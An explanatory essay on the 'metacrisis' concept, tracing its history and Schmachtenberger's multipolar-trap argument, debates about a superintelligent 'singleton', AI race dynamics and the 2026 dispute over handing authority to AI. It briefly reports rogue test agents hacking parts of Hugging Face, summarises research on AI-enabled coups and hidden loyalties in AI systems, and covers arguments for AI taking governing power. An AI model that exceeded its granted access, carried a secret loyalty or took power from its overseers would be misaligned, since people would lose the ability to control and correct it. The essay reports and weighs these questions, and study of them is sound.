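# The metacrisis and artificial intelligence: why AI is seen as both a cause and a possible remedy

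## 1970 to 2021: How the idea of a metacrisis took shape

The metacrisis is the claim that many global dangers arise from shared underlying causes and so form one crisis. The dangers usually listed include ecological damage, weapons of mass destruction, runaway technology and failing institutions. The claim's best-known proponent is Daniel Schmachtenberger, a social philosopher and co-founder of the Civilization Research Institute, a nonprofit that works to prevent risks to civilisation.

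In his account, artificial intelligence both accelerates the crisis and is part of the way out. In May 2023, in *Artificial Intelligence and The Superorganism*, an episode of Nate Hagens's podcast The Great Simplification, he argued that AI in the hands of today's companies, armies and governments is "an accelerant" of all the other dangers. He also said that avoiding catastrophe would take a new way of making decisions together, wiser than markets or present-day democracy, and that this system would use AI.

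Schmachtenberger blames the goals people pursue with technology and the competition that keeps them pursuing those goals. If these changed, people would use the same machines differently. This way of thinking predates the current AI boom, and most of the people who developed it were thinking about pollution, finance or education.

### From "problematique" to "metacrisis"

The usual starting point is *The Predicament of Mankind* (1970), a research proposal from The Club of Rome, an informal group of scientists, educators and business leaders. Hasan Özbekhan, who wrote it, listed 49 "continuous critical problems", including population growth, new weapons, pollution, outdated schooling and, at number 44, the growing habit of settling for technological solutions to everything. He argued that nobody could solve these problems one at a time, because a cure for one often makes another worse. Falling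 death rates in poor countries, for example, had led to overpopulation and more poverty. He called these linked problems the "problematique", a "meta-system of problems".

In the proposal, Özbekhan also estimated that one to five years remained for effective action on nuclear escalation, and five to seven on widening famine. No nuclear war followed. The Club then backed a computer simulation of the world, built at MIT, whose results appeared in 1972 as *The Limits to Growth*. Jones (2022) finds that many people now believe events have borne out the report's dire scenarios, but that several of its significant predictions failed. Later theorists of the metacrisis inherited the Club's interest in whole systems, along with the difficulty of checking a forecast about everything at once.

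The word "metacrisis" came later. According to The Wider Angle's *Metacrisis*, a history of the term, academic databases hold only a few uses from before 2010, all narrow (one concerns political stalemates in the Middle East). The broad sense seems to begin with a 2011 paper by David Lane and Sander van der Leeuw. They argued that the financial, energy and climate crises all stem from how society organises innovation. That March, van der Leeuw (2011) argued on a single slide in *Complexity Perspectives in Innovation and Social Change* that a sustainable society needs innovation even though innovation threatens sustainability, and that the only way out is to innovate differently.

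A European research project that began the same month worked from this idea. The University of Lausanne's summary, *The Innovation Society, Sustainability, and ICT*, describes a cycle in which new products change how people organise their lives, creating new needs that lead to more products. Damage to society and the environment builds up in the process, and people usually respond with more innovation, which starts the cycle again. But the project's planners also held that only computing could capture these chains of events in enough detail for anyone to anticipate them. Schmachtenberger's position on AI has the same structure, with AI in place of ordinary computing.

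In 2015 the term appeared in *Metatheory for the 21st Century*, an anthology that grew out of conferences between followers of two ambitious philosophies. Ken Wilber's integral theory tries to fit inner and outer, individual and collective views of the world into one scheme. Roy Bhaskar's critical realism holds that real but hidden mechanisms produce the events people observe. In the introduction, Mervyn Hartwig and his co-writers preferred "metacrisis" because they wanted a word that covered both the crises and how people interpret them, through science, religion or a general outlook on life. In an extract in P2P Foundation's *Meta-Crisis*, Hartwig and colleagues add that the idea counts against purely technological solutions.

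Integral Life's *Understanding and Responding to the Great Challenges of Our Time* credits two of those writers, Nicholas Hedlund and Sean Esbjörn-Hargens, with coining the word. The 2011 paper is evidence against this, though their circle did give the word a following. The theologian John Milbank and the political theorist Adrian Pabst wrote of a "meta-crisis of liberalism" in 2016, apparently independently of the anthology. *Mapping an Ecology of Integrative Approaches to Addressing the Meta-Crisis* (Nørgaard, Hedlund and Meglin, 2025) reports that the idea has since caught on in the "liminal web", a loose scene of people interested in integrative thought. Much of the argument for it is therefore in recorded conversations and essays, and its proponents have rarely put it in a form an experiment could refute.

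Schmachtenberger came to the word through these circles. He had long been interested in integral theory, and he worked closely with Zak Stein, a philosopher of education who had written a chapter of the 2015 anthology. Together they founded The Consilience Project, a publication about how the public makes sense of the world. In its *About the Project*, "metacrisis" covers both the world's interconnected problems and "the common underlying dynamics that give rise to them".

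Schmachtenberger added game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. He calls an underlying cause that keeps producing new catastrophic risks a "generator function". In his short statement of the idea, Civilization Emerging's *Solving The Generator Functions Of Existential Risk*, he names two: win-lose competition combined with ever more powerful technology, and man-made systems that use up the natural systems they depend on. In February 2019, *Solving a generation functions of existential risk* (Prljic, 2019) recommended a three-part podcast on the subject to an online discussion group.

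### How a metacrisis differs from a polycrisis

Many people think the world's crises are connected but don't claim that they share a root cause. They use the word "polycrisis" for several crises that happen together and worsen one another. The French thinkers Edgar Morin and Anne-Brigitte Kern introduced the term in 1993, and the historian Adam Tooze made it popular in the early 2020s. The Covid-19 pandemic is a common example, since a health emergency quickly caused trouble for schools and finance.

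Life Itself's April 2025 white paper *From Polycrisis to Metacrisis*, by Rufus Pollock and Rosie Bell, describes polycrisis as the set of symptoms and metacrisis as the illness. If they are right, the choice of word affects what people should do. Someone who blames the connections between crises will work on those connections, for example by adding spare hospital beds or making sure supply chains do not all depend on one port. Someone who believes the crises have a common cause will expect such measures to delay the harm at best, because that cause will produce a different crisis.

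Jonathan Rowson, a chess grandmaster who co-founded the charity Perspectiva, makes another case for "meta" in Perspecteeva's *Prefixing the World*. He complains that "polycrisis" turns people into despairing spectators of a world too complex to act on. The word may have that effect, but that is not evidence that the crises share a cause. Rowson believes they do share one, which he describes as "a deep and pervasive misreading of reality".

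The distinction between metacrisis and polycrisis is also less clear than advocates of the terms suggest. Hedlund holds that the metacrisis has roots in every dimension of life: psychological, cultural, biological and social. As The Wider Angle points out, a crisis with causes everywhere looks much like a polycrisis. According to the essay *Meta-Crisis?*, writers on the subject don't agree on a definition. Schmachtenberger's version is easier to examine than most because it rests on a mechanism that fits in a small table.

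### Two AI companies in a trap

The mechanism is the multipolar trap, a situation in which each competitor gains by doing something that leaves all of them worse off when they all do it. The blogger Scott Alexander popularised the term in 2014, along with the nickname "Moloch".

Suppose two companies are building similar AI systems. Each can be careful and test its system thoroughly before release, or it can rush. The numbers are illustrative. Higher numbers are better for the company, and they include everything the company itself cares about.

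| | Company B is careful | Company B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A is careful** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **Company A rushes** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by rushing. If B rushes, A gets 0 by being careful and 1 by rushing. So A gets one point more by rushing, whatever B does. B has the same payoffs and reasons the same way, so both rush and get 1 when they could have had 3. This can happen even if neither is foolish or wicked. A mutual promise to be careful does not help, since each would gain by breaking it.

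The table also covers only the two companies. If a rushed system harms the public, that harm is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the decision that produced it. Good intentions can also produce externalities. On The Jim Rutt Show, Schmachtenberger gave the example of growing plants to take carbon dioxide out of the air. If farmers use nitrogen fertiliser to speed this up, they may help the climate but also enlarge the ocean's dead zones. In 1970, Özbekhan had made much the same observation about death rates and poverty.

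If an outside authority deducts 2 points for rushing, a company that rushes alone gets 2 points instead of 4, which is less than the 3 it would get by being careful. If both rush, each gets −1, and either would do better to be careful and get 0. Being careful is now the better choice in both cases, so both companies choose it and get 3, and the authority never has to deduct any points.

Rushing scored only one point more than being careful, so any penalty above 1 would have worked if it was certain. If the authority catches only some of the companies that rush, a penalty of 2 is enough only when it catches more than half of them. The authority also has to cover both companies, because a rule that binds only A makes A careful while B still rushes, which gives A 0 and B 4. Schmachtenberger described the fear of this outcome on The Great Simplification, speaking as an imagined American policymaker: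 "if we regulate and China won't, then we lose".

In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 7*, Jim Rutt, playing the "cheerful skeptic", suggested that democratic governments could enforce the rule. They would first have to get money out of politics, and could then make companies pay the full price of their externalities. Schmachtenberger thought this impossible. One reason, which he had explained earlier in the conversation, was that the profits from a harmful activity give its owners the means to influence the laws against it. This makes honest enforcement difficult, but it doesn't show that it is impossible.

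### Culture or incentives

Most other writers on the metacrisis look for the root cause in people's minds. In a 2022 essay, Stein calls the metacrisis a "generalised educational crisis", in which societies fail to pass on meaning, understanding, capability and legitimate authority from one generation to the next. In *Tasting the Pickle* (2021), Rowson describes a missing global "We", political thinking that defeats its own purposes and a disenchanted view of the world. Pollock and Bell trace both climate breakdown and runaway AI to the modern worldview, with its belief that humans stand apart from nature, its individualism and its faith in material progress.

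Schmachtenberger disagrees with all of them, arguing that changing people's values is not enough while the incentives stay the same. An AI company that adopted a culture of wisdom and careful governance would probably lose its market to one that put speed first.

The two-company table helps illustrate their disagreement. Suppose the managers of both companies would feel so bad about rushing that it would be worth 2 points less to them. Conscience then has the same effect as the penalty, and no authority is necessary. But if only A's managers have a conscience, A gets 0 and B gets 4, and after a few rounds A may no longer exist. On these numbers, Schmachtenberger's argument is stronger.

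The numbers would be different if customers disliked careless companies so much that a lone rusher got only 2. A careful company facing a careful rival would then have no reason to rush, since it would get 3 by staying careful and 2 by rushing. It would still rush if it expected its rival to, because it would get 1 instead of 0. Each company's choice would depend on what it expected of the other, so the shared habits and trust that Rowson and Stein care about could settle the outcome without any penalty. Rowson cites Elinor Ostrom's work on how real communities solve problems of this kind, and argues that their success or failure has emotional, educational and spiritual roots. Which table describes the AI industry is a factual question that neither side can answer from theory.

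### Three possible futures, and where AI comes in

Enforcement gets harder at a global scale, and Schmachtenberger's best-known picture of the future comes from this problem. An attractor is a state towards which a changing system tends to move, as a marble in a bowl rolls to the bottom. In The Consilience Project's *In Search of the Third Attractor Part 1* (2022), he describes two likely attractors for a civilisation whose technology keeps growing in power. The first is chaotic breakdown, and the second is oppressive central control that people build to prevent the breakdown.

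On his account, trying to escape either outcome leads towards the other. While rival groups have no common authority, they stay in their traps, with stronger tools each year. An authority strong enough to bind them all would have nobody left to check it, and could become corrupt. He calls a hoped-for stable future that avoids both catastrophe and oppressive central control the "third attractor". The word "attractor" implies that a society near that state would tend to move towards it and return to it after a shock, but naming the state is not evidence that this would happen.

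AI bears on all three futures, and explaining how requires three terms. An AI agent is an AI system that takes many steps on its own to complete a task. A superintelligence would be an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Alignment means making a system pursue the goals and values it is meant to serve.

That definition leaves open whose goals those are. An AI perfectly aligned with company A would help company A rush. Schmachtenberger therefore does not treat alignment as a purely technical problem. He thinks the builders have to be aligned before their AI can be. He told Hagens that a group that wants something narrower than the flourishing of all life will build AI that serves the narrower aim. He counts national advantage and quarterly profit among such aims.

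This creates a problem for the theory, because safe AI has to wait for institutions that have escaped the trap, and those institutions may need AI to escape. On The Great Simplification, Schmachtenberger suggested beginning with limited tools and expressly excluded artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities. He said that nobody founding a democracy today would copy the design of 1776. They would consider voting from home, digital identity, cryptographic records of where information came from, and AI that gathers data from large numbers of people.

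## 2006 to 2014: Superintelligence as a way to end destructive competition

Schmachtenberger wants people to use AI tools to build better institutions, and he rejects the idea of a central AI ruler. In an older line of thought, the AI itself would be the institution. In the example of the two companies, a penalty from an outside authority was enough to make both careful, but it was hard to find an authority that covered everyone. Between 2005 and 2014, three writers developed the argument that a superintelligence could be that authority.

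Their combined argument has four steps:

1. Competition wears away every value that does not help someone win.
2. No competitor can stop alone, because its rivals would overtake it.
3. Only a power above all the competitors can stop them together.
4. A superintelligence aligned with human values could be that power.

Scott Alexander gave the fullest account of destructive competition. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, named the kind of power that could end it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI risk researcher at the Singularity Institute, a small research group in California, explained how a single AI might gain that power. The three were not equally confident in their arguments.

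### Why the fish farmers cannot stop

Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) includes the example of a lake with a thousand fish farms. Each farm would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but its waste costs every farm on the lake $1 a month, so when all of them pollute, nobody earns anything. If every farm runs a filter, which costs $300 a month, each earns $700. If one farmer, Steve, then switches his filter off, he earns $999 and the others earn $699.

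Every other farmer now has the same incentive, because switching off a filter saves $300 and adds only $1 to the farmer's own losses from pollution. As long as fewer than 300 farms have switched off, those farms still earn more than the $700 they made when everyone cooperated. Beyond that point every farmer is worse off than before, but each one still running a filter would gain $299 by stopping, and those who keep filtering to protect the lake go broke first.

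Alexander thinks the same thing happens wherever people compete hard for one thing and can get more of it by giving up something else they value. Someone gives it up and pulls ahead. The rest copy them or disappear, and the survivors end up level again, but without the thing they gave up. His examples include arms races and political corruption.

Alexander gives several reasons why most of life is not this bleak. Sometimes there are resources to spare, so nobody has to compete to the limit. There are also physical limits, since even a ruthless employer has to let workers eat and sleep. Companies and politicians usually have to please somebody, and people can coordinate through laws and customs. Alexander worries that technology will weaken all of these restraints, for instance by letting firms replace people with machines that don't need sleep.

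This is the boldest part of the argument, and his evidence for it is mostly vivid cases. They show that competition can destroy things people value, but not that it will eventually destroy all of them. Technology can also strengthen restraints, as satellites did by making arms treaties easier to check.

### A single power at the top

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defined a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and controls the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. The short paper appeared in a philosophy journal in 2006.

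The definition is deliberately broad. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a friendly superintelligent machine. It could even be a moral code, if the people who kept it treated one another better than they treated outsiders and so gave everyone a reason to join. Such a code would need no machine, and it is close to the shared habits and trust that Rowson hopes for.

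In Bostrom's account, all singletons can solve global coordination problems. A singleton could end arms races, stop one state from using a decisive technological lead to harm everyone else, and change which traits succeed if evolution were taking humanity somewhere dreadful. He thought it more likely than not that life from Earth would eventually form a singleton, partly because human societies have grown from bands of hunter-gatherers into nation states and international bodies. He did not say the result would be welcome, writing that singletons "could be good, bad, or neutral."

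Yudkowsky's account of how an AI could get there built on a 1965 idea from the mathematician I. J. Good, who proposed that a machine clever enough to improve itself would find still more improvements and quickly leave human intelligence behind. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, uses Good's name for this process, the "intelligence explosion".

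Yudkowsky's *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008), a book chapter that he had drafted by August 2006, argues that one careful team could protect everybody if two assumptions hold. The first is that an unfriendly AI could wipe out humanity if it were the first to pass a critical threshold of capability. The second is that a friendly AI that got there first could stop hostile AIs from arising or doing harm. Yudkowsky called relying on one team a "local" strategy because it does not depend on most people cooperating. Persuading the whole world to give up a technology would require unanimity, which he considered impossible.

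He admitted he had no precise calculation, but thought sudden jumps in intelligence were the most likely course. He was much less confident that anyone would give such an AI the right goals. The chapter opens with the warning that the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude "too early that they understand it".

Alexander drew these ideas together. He rejected human kings, whom some of his readers admired, as a solution because a king still has to compete with other kings. The only way out, he wrote, was to "install a Gardener over the entire universe who optimizes for human values". He had been reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published that year, and concluded from it that a Gardener was within reach. He was sure that people would soon give something enormous power, but he did not know what: "It might be Moloch. But it might be something on our side."

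### Does ending a trap take a ruler?

Competitors have sometimes ended destructive competition by penalising one another, without a higher authority. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to phase out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer and to restrict trade in them with countries that stayed out. Every country eventually joined. It helped that only a few companies made the chemicals and that those companies soon had substitutes to sell.

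Bostrom best answered cases like this in 2019, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Humanity has drawn many white balls and some grey ones, but no black one, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large factories, and Bostrom asked what would have happened if anyone could have made them at home.

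A treaty between governments would not be much use then, because if one person in a million wanted to set off such a bomb, that would be about 8,000 people. Bostrom hypothesizes that continued technological progress will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition", in which governments cannot reliably prevent crimes before they happen, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and among billions of people there are always some who would do almost anything.

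His remedies were very effective policing and strong global governance. To show what the policing might involve, he imagined everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones. AI would screen the recordings and alert human officers. He acknowledged that the same system could serve a tyrant. He left open whether the hypothesis is true, but thought it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

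If Bostrom is right, agreements like the Montreal Protocol are not enough, and the case for some kind of global authority is strong. That authority would not have to be an AI. In his sketch, software does the monitoring and people make the decisions. The sketch also closely resembles the oppressive central control that Schmachtenberger wants to avoid.

### Getting the ruler right the first time

If the world needs a singleton and only an AI could fill that role, its makers would have to align it before it took power, because nobody could overrule it later. Yudkowsky distinguished technical failure, in which the AI does not do what its makers intended, from philosophical failure, in which it does but they intended the wrong thing. As an example of philosophical failure, he imagined well-meaning programmers in the early twentieth century who build an AI to bring about communism because they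 believe it will make people happy.

Today the world has some protection against mistakes like theirs. Bostrom pointed out that when a state adopts a ruinous economic system, its rivals may overtake it, its people may leave, and its reformers can look to other countries for a better one. Under a singleton, he wrote, "all the eggs are in one basket." A bad one would have no rivals, and there would be no other countries to move to or learn from, so with good enough surveillance it might last forever. The competition that Alexander wants to abolish therefore also corrects errors, and abolishing it is safe only if the ruler makes no serious ones.

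The argument requires an AI that people can trust with everything, and present-day systems are a long way from that standard. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that in July 2026, hundreds of rogue test agents from OpenAI hacked parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Those agents were not superintelligent, and methods may improve, but for now people can't always trust an AI even during a test.

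Building the ruling AI is also a competition. Suppose two labs are racing. Each thinks its own AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if the lab works slowly and 20% if it hurries, and that its rival's AI is twice as dangerous, at 20% and 40%. A lab that goes slowly against a hurrying rival will lose the race and face the 40% risk, so it hurries too, hoping to win and face 20%. When both labs reason this way, each sees a 20% risk if it wins and 40% if it loses, instead of the 10% and 20% it would see if both worked slowly.

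In this example, a lab that cared only about safety would go slowly if it could be sure its rival would too. With an even chance of winning, it would then face an average risk of 15%, compared with 20% if it hurried. Trust could therefore solve the problem, unless one of the labs also wanted the profits or power of being first. In 2013, Bostrom, Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman built a fuller model of such a race in *Racing to the Precipice*. They found that more teams and more hostility between them can raise the danger, and were surprised to find that better information about each team's capabilities can too.

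In 2026 Alexander defended something like the hurrying lab's reasoning. He wants to leave room for what he calls "plan C", in which the good AI companies go as fast as they can, use their lead to work on safety, and release their AI only when less careful rivals are about to catch up. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replied in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that plan C amounts to the same thing as the openly nationalistic case for racing, since both sides say they are the good guys and must get there first. Buterin may be underrating the difference a lead would make if the leader really spent it on safety. But every competitor can make this argument about itself, which is enough to keep them all racing.

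The winner might also want the power for itself. In April 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a study for the research organisation Forethought. Anyone who seizes power today needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and many coups have failed because they refused. AI that could do their work would remove that obstacle. According to the study, a coup could become possible if leaders openly made AI systems loyal to themselves, if somebody built in a secret loyalty that was hard to detect, or if a small group kept the most powerful capabilities to itself.

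No coup of this kind has happened yet, so the study relies on reasoning and on the history of ordinary coups. Its recommendations include training AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, checking them for hidden loyalties, and giving more than one group access to the strongest ones. These measures all spread power, whereas a plan for a singleton concentrates it. During the handover, a few people at one company or in one government would control an AI that was about to gain power over everyone.

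Bostrom replies that a singleton need not be a monolith. Its inhabitants or their elected representatives could set its goals. A superintelligent singleton might enforce a few background rules and otherwise go almost unnoticed, and a good one could deliberately keep many different societies alive as insurance against its own mistakes. These possibilities make a singleton more attractive, but they don't help anyone choose the right machine to create it. Alexander replies that if people refuse to appoint a Gardener, competition will determine the future instead of them, with better technology every year. The strength of his reply depends on whether one expects competition to eventually destroy everything of value or treaties and customs to hold.

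Yudkowsky has since dropped the practical conclusion. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares argue that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence and that governments should ban attempts to build one. A ban would need the kind of worldwide cooperation that he thought impossible in 2008, but he now seems to consider it more likely than a careful team successfully aligning a superintelligence.

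### The dispute of November 2026

By the autumn of 2026, people in San Francisco were using the word "handoverism" for the view that humanity should entrust its future to AI. Teslo (2026) says in *Handing over humanity* that many people who build AI regard this as one of the better outcomes. She quotes a new essay by Alexander, who still holds much the same position as in 2014. If people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, he writes, "I'd rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity". Teslo asks how anyone could establish that an AI was fully aligned, and what role the consent of most of humanity would play.

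Alexander also discusses milder arrangements. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists five versions of handover: "Kemalist AI", "President Claude", "Parliament of Angels", "Night Watchman" and "God". The night watchman is an old image for a state that does little beyond keeping order, close to the nearly invisible enforcer Bostrom described.

The argument reached the national press on 25 November, when Axios published *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026). Citing unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, Mills reported that some employees of Anthropic, the company that makes the AI system Claude, think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. She also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had argued in a February interview that where lives or safety are at stake, "we really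 want to turn it over" to AI. But he had also said that there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people made worse decisions.

The article set these remarks beside statements from rivals. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had written that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Neither named Anthropic. A spokesperson for Anthropic told Axios that Amodei had often spoken up for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

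Amodei answered the same day. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes him as calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He accused Axios of blurring the difference between an AI that governs society and one that carries out a task from start to finish, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report.

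He also accused his rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Altman had called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" that month, so the two men say nearly the same thing on the main question.

Outsiders disagree about whether to believe Amodei's denial that he supports handover to AI. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he does, and says that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the denial consistent with everything Amodei has said in public. The most awkward evidence is an Anthropic slide, made public in a lawsuit, that describes a "utopia ruled by god in a box".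 Mowshowitz dates it to 2023 and doubts that it was fully approved by the company.

Amodei's distinction between governing and doing a task matters for the older argument because a singleton has to govern. Someone can want millions of self-driving cars, which only do a task, without wanting a Gardener. But competition can turn many small tasks into something like government without anyone choosing it. One of Amodei's own examples suggests this. In February, he reasoned like a competitor in a trap when he said that fully autonomous weapons might become necessary to defend democracy if its adversaries deployed them first.

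Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and among the firmest opponents of handover, sees the same difficulty. In an October lecture at Harvard, published as *The Silent Consensus* (2026), he attacked the industry's belief that machines will inevitably take charge. According to The Harvard Crimson, he said that people who held this belief five or ten years ago would have predicted far more unemployment by now. But he conceded that if AI companies running without people begin to beat human ones, "many foundational tenets of liberalism may well have to go out the window". In that scenario, competition would hand power to machines and then continue, whereas Alexander wanted the handover to end it.

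OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, issued on 30 November by Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman, proposes shared safety standards as a remedy. Downes (2026), in a comment with the same title, picks out its two principles: changing limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become, and a requirement that developers show their safeguards are sufficient before they pass each new threshold of capability. He reads this as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. Altman and Brockman also praise commercial competition for driving progress and helping to prevent a concentration of power. They are right that a single winner would be dangerous, but each competitor also has a reason to break a limit that the others keep. Mowshowitz thinks that every alternative to handover so far, except not building superintelligence at all, is either worse or would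 soon collapse.

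## 2017 to 2024: The argument that the risks form one crisis

People who want to end destructive competition altogether, whether through a Gardener or a third attractor, need to show that smaller repairs would not be enough. Schmachtenberger argues that they would not be, because the dangers share a few causes. He developed this argument in podcasts and short online texts in the late 2010s. Its longest written version is the Consilience Project's *Development in Progress* (2024), an essay the length of a short book.

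### From a few causes to many dangers

The argument has six steps:

1. People, companies and states compete in ways that let the winner harm rivals or the natural world.
2. They judge success by narrow measures such as profit or military strength, so harm that these measures leave out keeps building up.
3. Technology multiplies the damage each competitor can do, and nobody can make the whole world give it up.
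4. Markets and governments cannot reliably restrain the competitors.
5. Rivalry, uncounted costs and growing power therefore keep producing new dangers, and any one of several could bring civilisation down.
6. Removing a single danger buys little time, so people have to change the causes.

Schmachtenberger calls the situation in step 5 "overdetermined", like the death of a deer when two hunters each fire a fatal shot. Stopping one hunter would not save the deer.

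On The Jim Rutt Show, Schmachtenberger used lions and gazelles to explain the role of technology. Mutations reach predators and prey at about the same rate, so when lions get a little faster, the slowest gazelles die and the herd gets faster too. People broke this balance because they can invent tools far more quickly than other species can evolve defences. Fish, for example, have had no time to adapt to trawlers with mile-long nets. Power among people has also become more unequal. The strongest lion is perhaps twice as strong as an ordinary one, but he estimated that a president with nuclear weapons may have billions of times the killing power of a private citizen. Rivals copy each new weapon or technique, so the first to use it soon loses the advantage, but all of them still have the added power.

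On another podcast, Future Thinkers, he stressed that the behaviour itself is old. Armed drones do what catapults and cannons did, and farmers have ruined soil for thousands of years. The damage used to stay local, but today's weapons and supply chains span the world.

The Consilience Project's first example of uncounted costs is a petrol additive. In 1921 Thomas Midgley Jr., a chemist at General Motors, found that tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking. It also spread lead, a nerve poison, through the air. American cars released more than 200 million pounds of lead in 1979, and the last country to ban leaded petrol for ordinary cars did so in 2021.

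Schmachtenberger thinks such cases are the rule, because inventing something takes far less work than checking everything it might do over the following decades. He compared the checking to NP-hard problems in computer science, for which no known method stays fast as the problem grows. He gave no proof, and the comparison is loose, but Midgley's case illustrates the difference in effort. Midgley only had to find an additive that worked, while a full safety check would have had to trace the lead into children's brains around the world.

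On step 4, the Consilience Project repeats Schmachtenberger's point that profits buy influence over the law, and adds that new products spread before lawmakers understand them. It overstates the case by claiming that ordinary Americans' opinions have almost no effect on policy. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) that rich and middle-income Americans agree on about nine policies in ten, and that when the two groups disagree, middle-income Americans get their way nearly half the time. Money may still shape which policies are considered, but step 4 depends on a stronger claim.

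### Ten dangers and a common cause

An invented example shows why the argument is attractive. Suppose a civilisation faces ten independent dangers, each with a 1% chance of destroying it in any year. Its chance of surviving a year is 0.99 to the tenth power, or about 90.4%, which leaves a 9.6% chance of disaster. The table compares several possible responses to these dangers.

| What people do | Yearly chance of disaster | Average wait for disaster |
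|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.6% | 10.5 years |
| Eliminate one danger completely | 8.6% | 11.6 years |
| Halve a cause that accounts for all of every danger | 4.9% | 20.5 years |
| Halve a cause that accounts for a fifth of every danger | 8.6% | 11.6 years |
| Reduce a cause that accounts for all of every danger by a tenth | 8.6% | 11.6 years |

Eliminating one danger gains about a year, and halving a common cause gains ten. But the larger gain depends on the common cause being real and on people being able to reduce it. If rivalry accounts for only a fifth of each danger, halving it achieves no more than eliminating one danger would. The same is true if rivalry accounts for all of each danger but people can reduce it by only a tenth. Nobody has ever halved rivalry between states, whereas people have eliminated particular dangers such as smallpox, so eliminating one danger may be the more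 realistic goal.

The dangers may also be unequal. If one had a 5% chance of occurring each year and the other nine had 0.5% each, the yearly chance of at least one would be 9.2%. Eliminating the largest danger would reduce that to 4.4%, while halving all ten would reduce it to 4.7%. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, gave similarly unequal estimates in *The Precipice* (2020). He put the chance that AI destroys humanity's long-term potential within a century at one in ten, compared with one in thirty for engineered pandemics and one in a thousand each for nuclear war and climate change. These are personal judgements, but someone who shares them has a good reason to work on AI first.

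In Civilization Emerging's *Critical Factors*, an undated outline, Schmachtenberger accepts that "radical investment" can hopefully slow the dangers one at a time, but he calls them inevitable while the underlying causes remain. A yearly risk that never falls does make disaster nearly certain eventually, but that is still true if the common cause is halved and the risk then stays constant. At a constant 4.9% a year, the chance of surviving a century is below 1%. To last, a civilisation has to keep lowering its risk year after year, whether by addressing the underlying causes or the separate dangers.

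*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) argues that economic growth could lower the chance that a catastrophe ever happens, even though faster technological development may raise the yearly risk in the short run. First, faster development means less time at each dangerous stage. If a stage carries a 1% yearly risk, spending 20 years there means an 18% chance of disaster, while spending 10 years there means less than 10%. Second, richer societies will give up more for safety, so risk could rise at first and later fall.

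They make an exception when policy fails badly enough or when the acceleration is itself dangerous. Schmachtenberger believes policy is failing that badly, so the disagreement is largely about how well governments work.

### How crises spread

Academic research on connected crises is mostly about how trouble passes from one system to another. Michael Lawrence and colleagues gave an influential account in 2024. *Hosting is not capturing* (2026), a study of Hungary's electric-vehicle battery industry, summarises their argument that a crisis begins when a fast trigger meets a slow-building stress. The crisis can then spread through stresses that several systems share, through knock-on effects, or through feedback that makes the original trouble worse. In 2010, for example, a heatwave ruined much of Russia's wheat, the government banned exports, and bread became more expensive in countries the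 heatwave had not reached.

A shared stress can be the common cause of only some crises. Heat, for example, may explain why harvests and power grids fail in the same summer, but it does not explain an arms race. Constantin Arnscheidt and colleagues (2025) took a similar approach to global catastrophes. According to *Metacrisis as a Framework for AI Governance*, an essay that compares Schmachtenberger's ideas with mainstream AI policy research, work in this area distinguishes hazards from the weaknesses that expose people to them and from the processes that amplify the damage. All of this can be right whether or not the hazards have a common root.

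*Towards a theory of coupled sociopolitical events-planetary boundaries* (2025) proposes a mathematical definition of polycrisis. A set of social and political events qualifies when at least two of its measures are rising over time, driven by damage to the Earth's life-support systems. A definition like this could help researchers agree on when a polycrisis is under way. However, two rising measures may have one cause or two, so researchers would need a further test to determine which.

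Crises can make each other much worse without sharing a cause. An emergency service that can answer ten calls an hour could handle a flood that produces eight calls an hour, or an unrelated power cut that produces eight. If both happen at the same time, six callers an hour get no help. A city could solve this by hiring more staff, without knowing what causes floods or power cuts.

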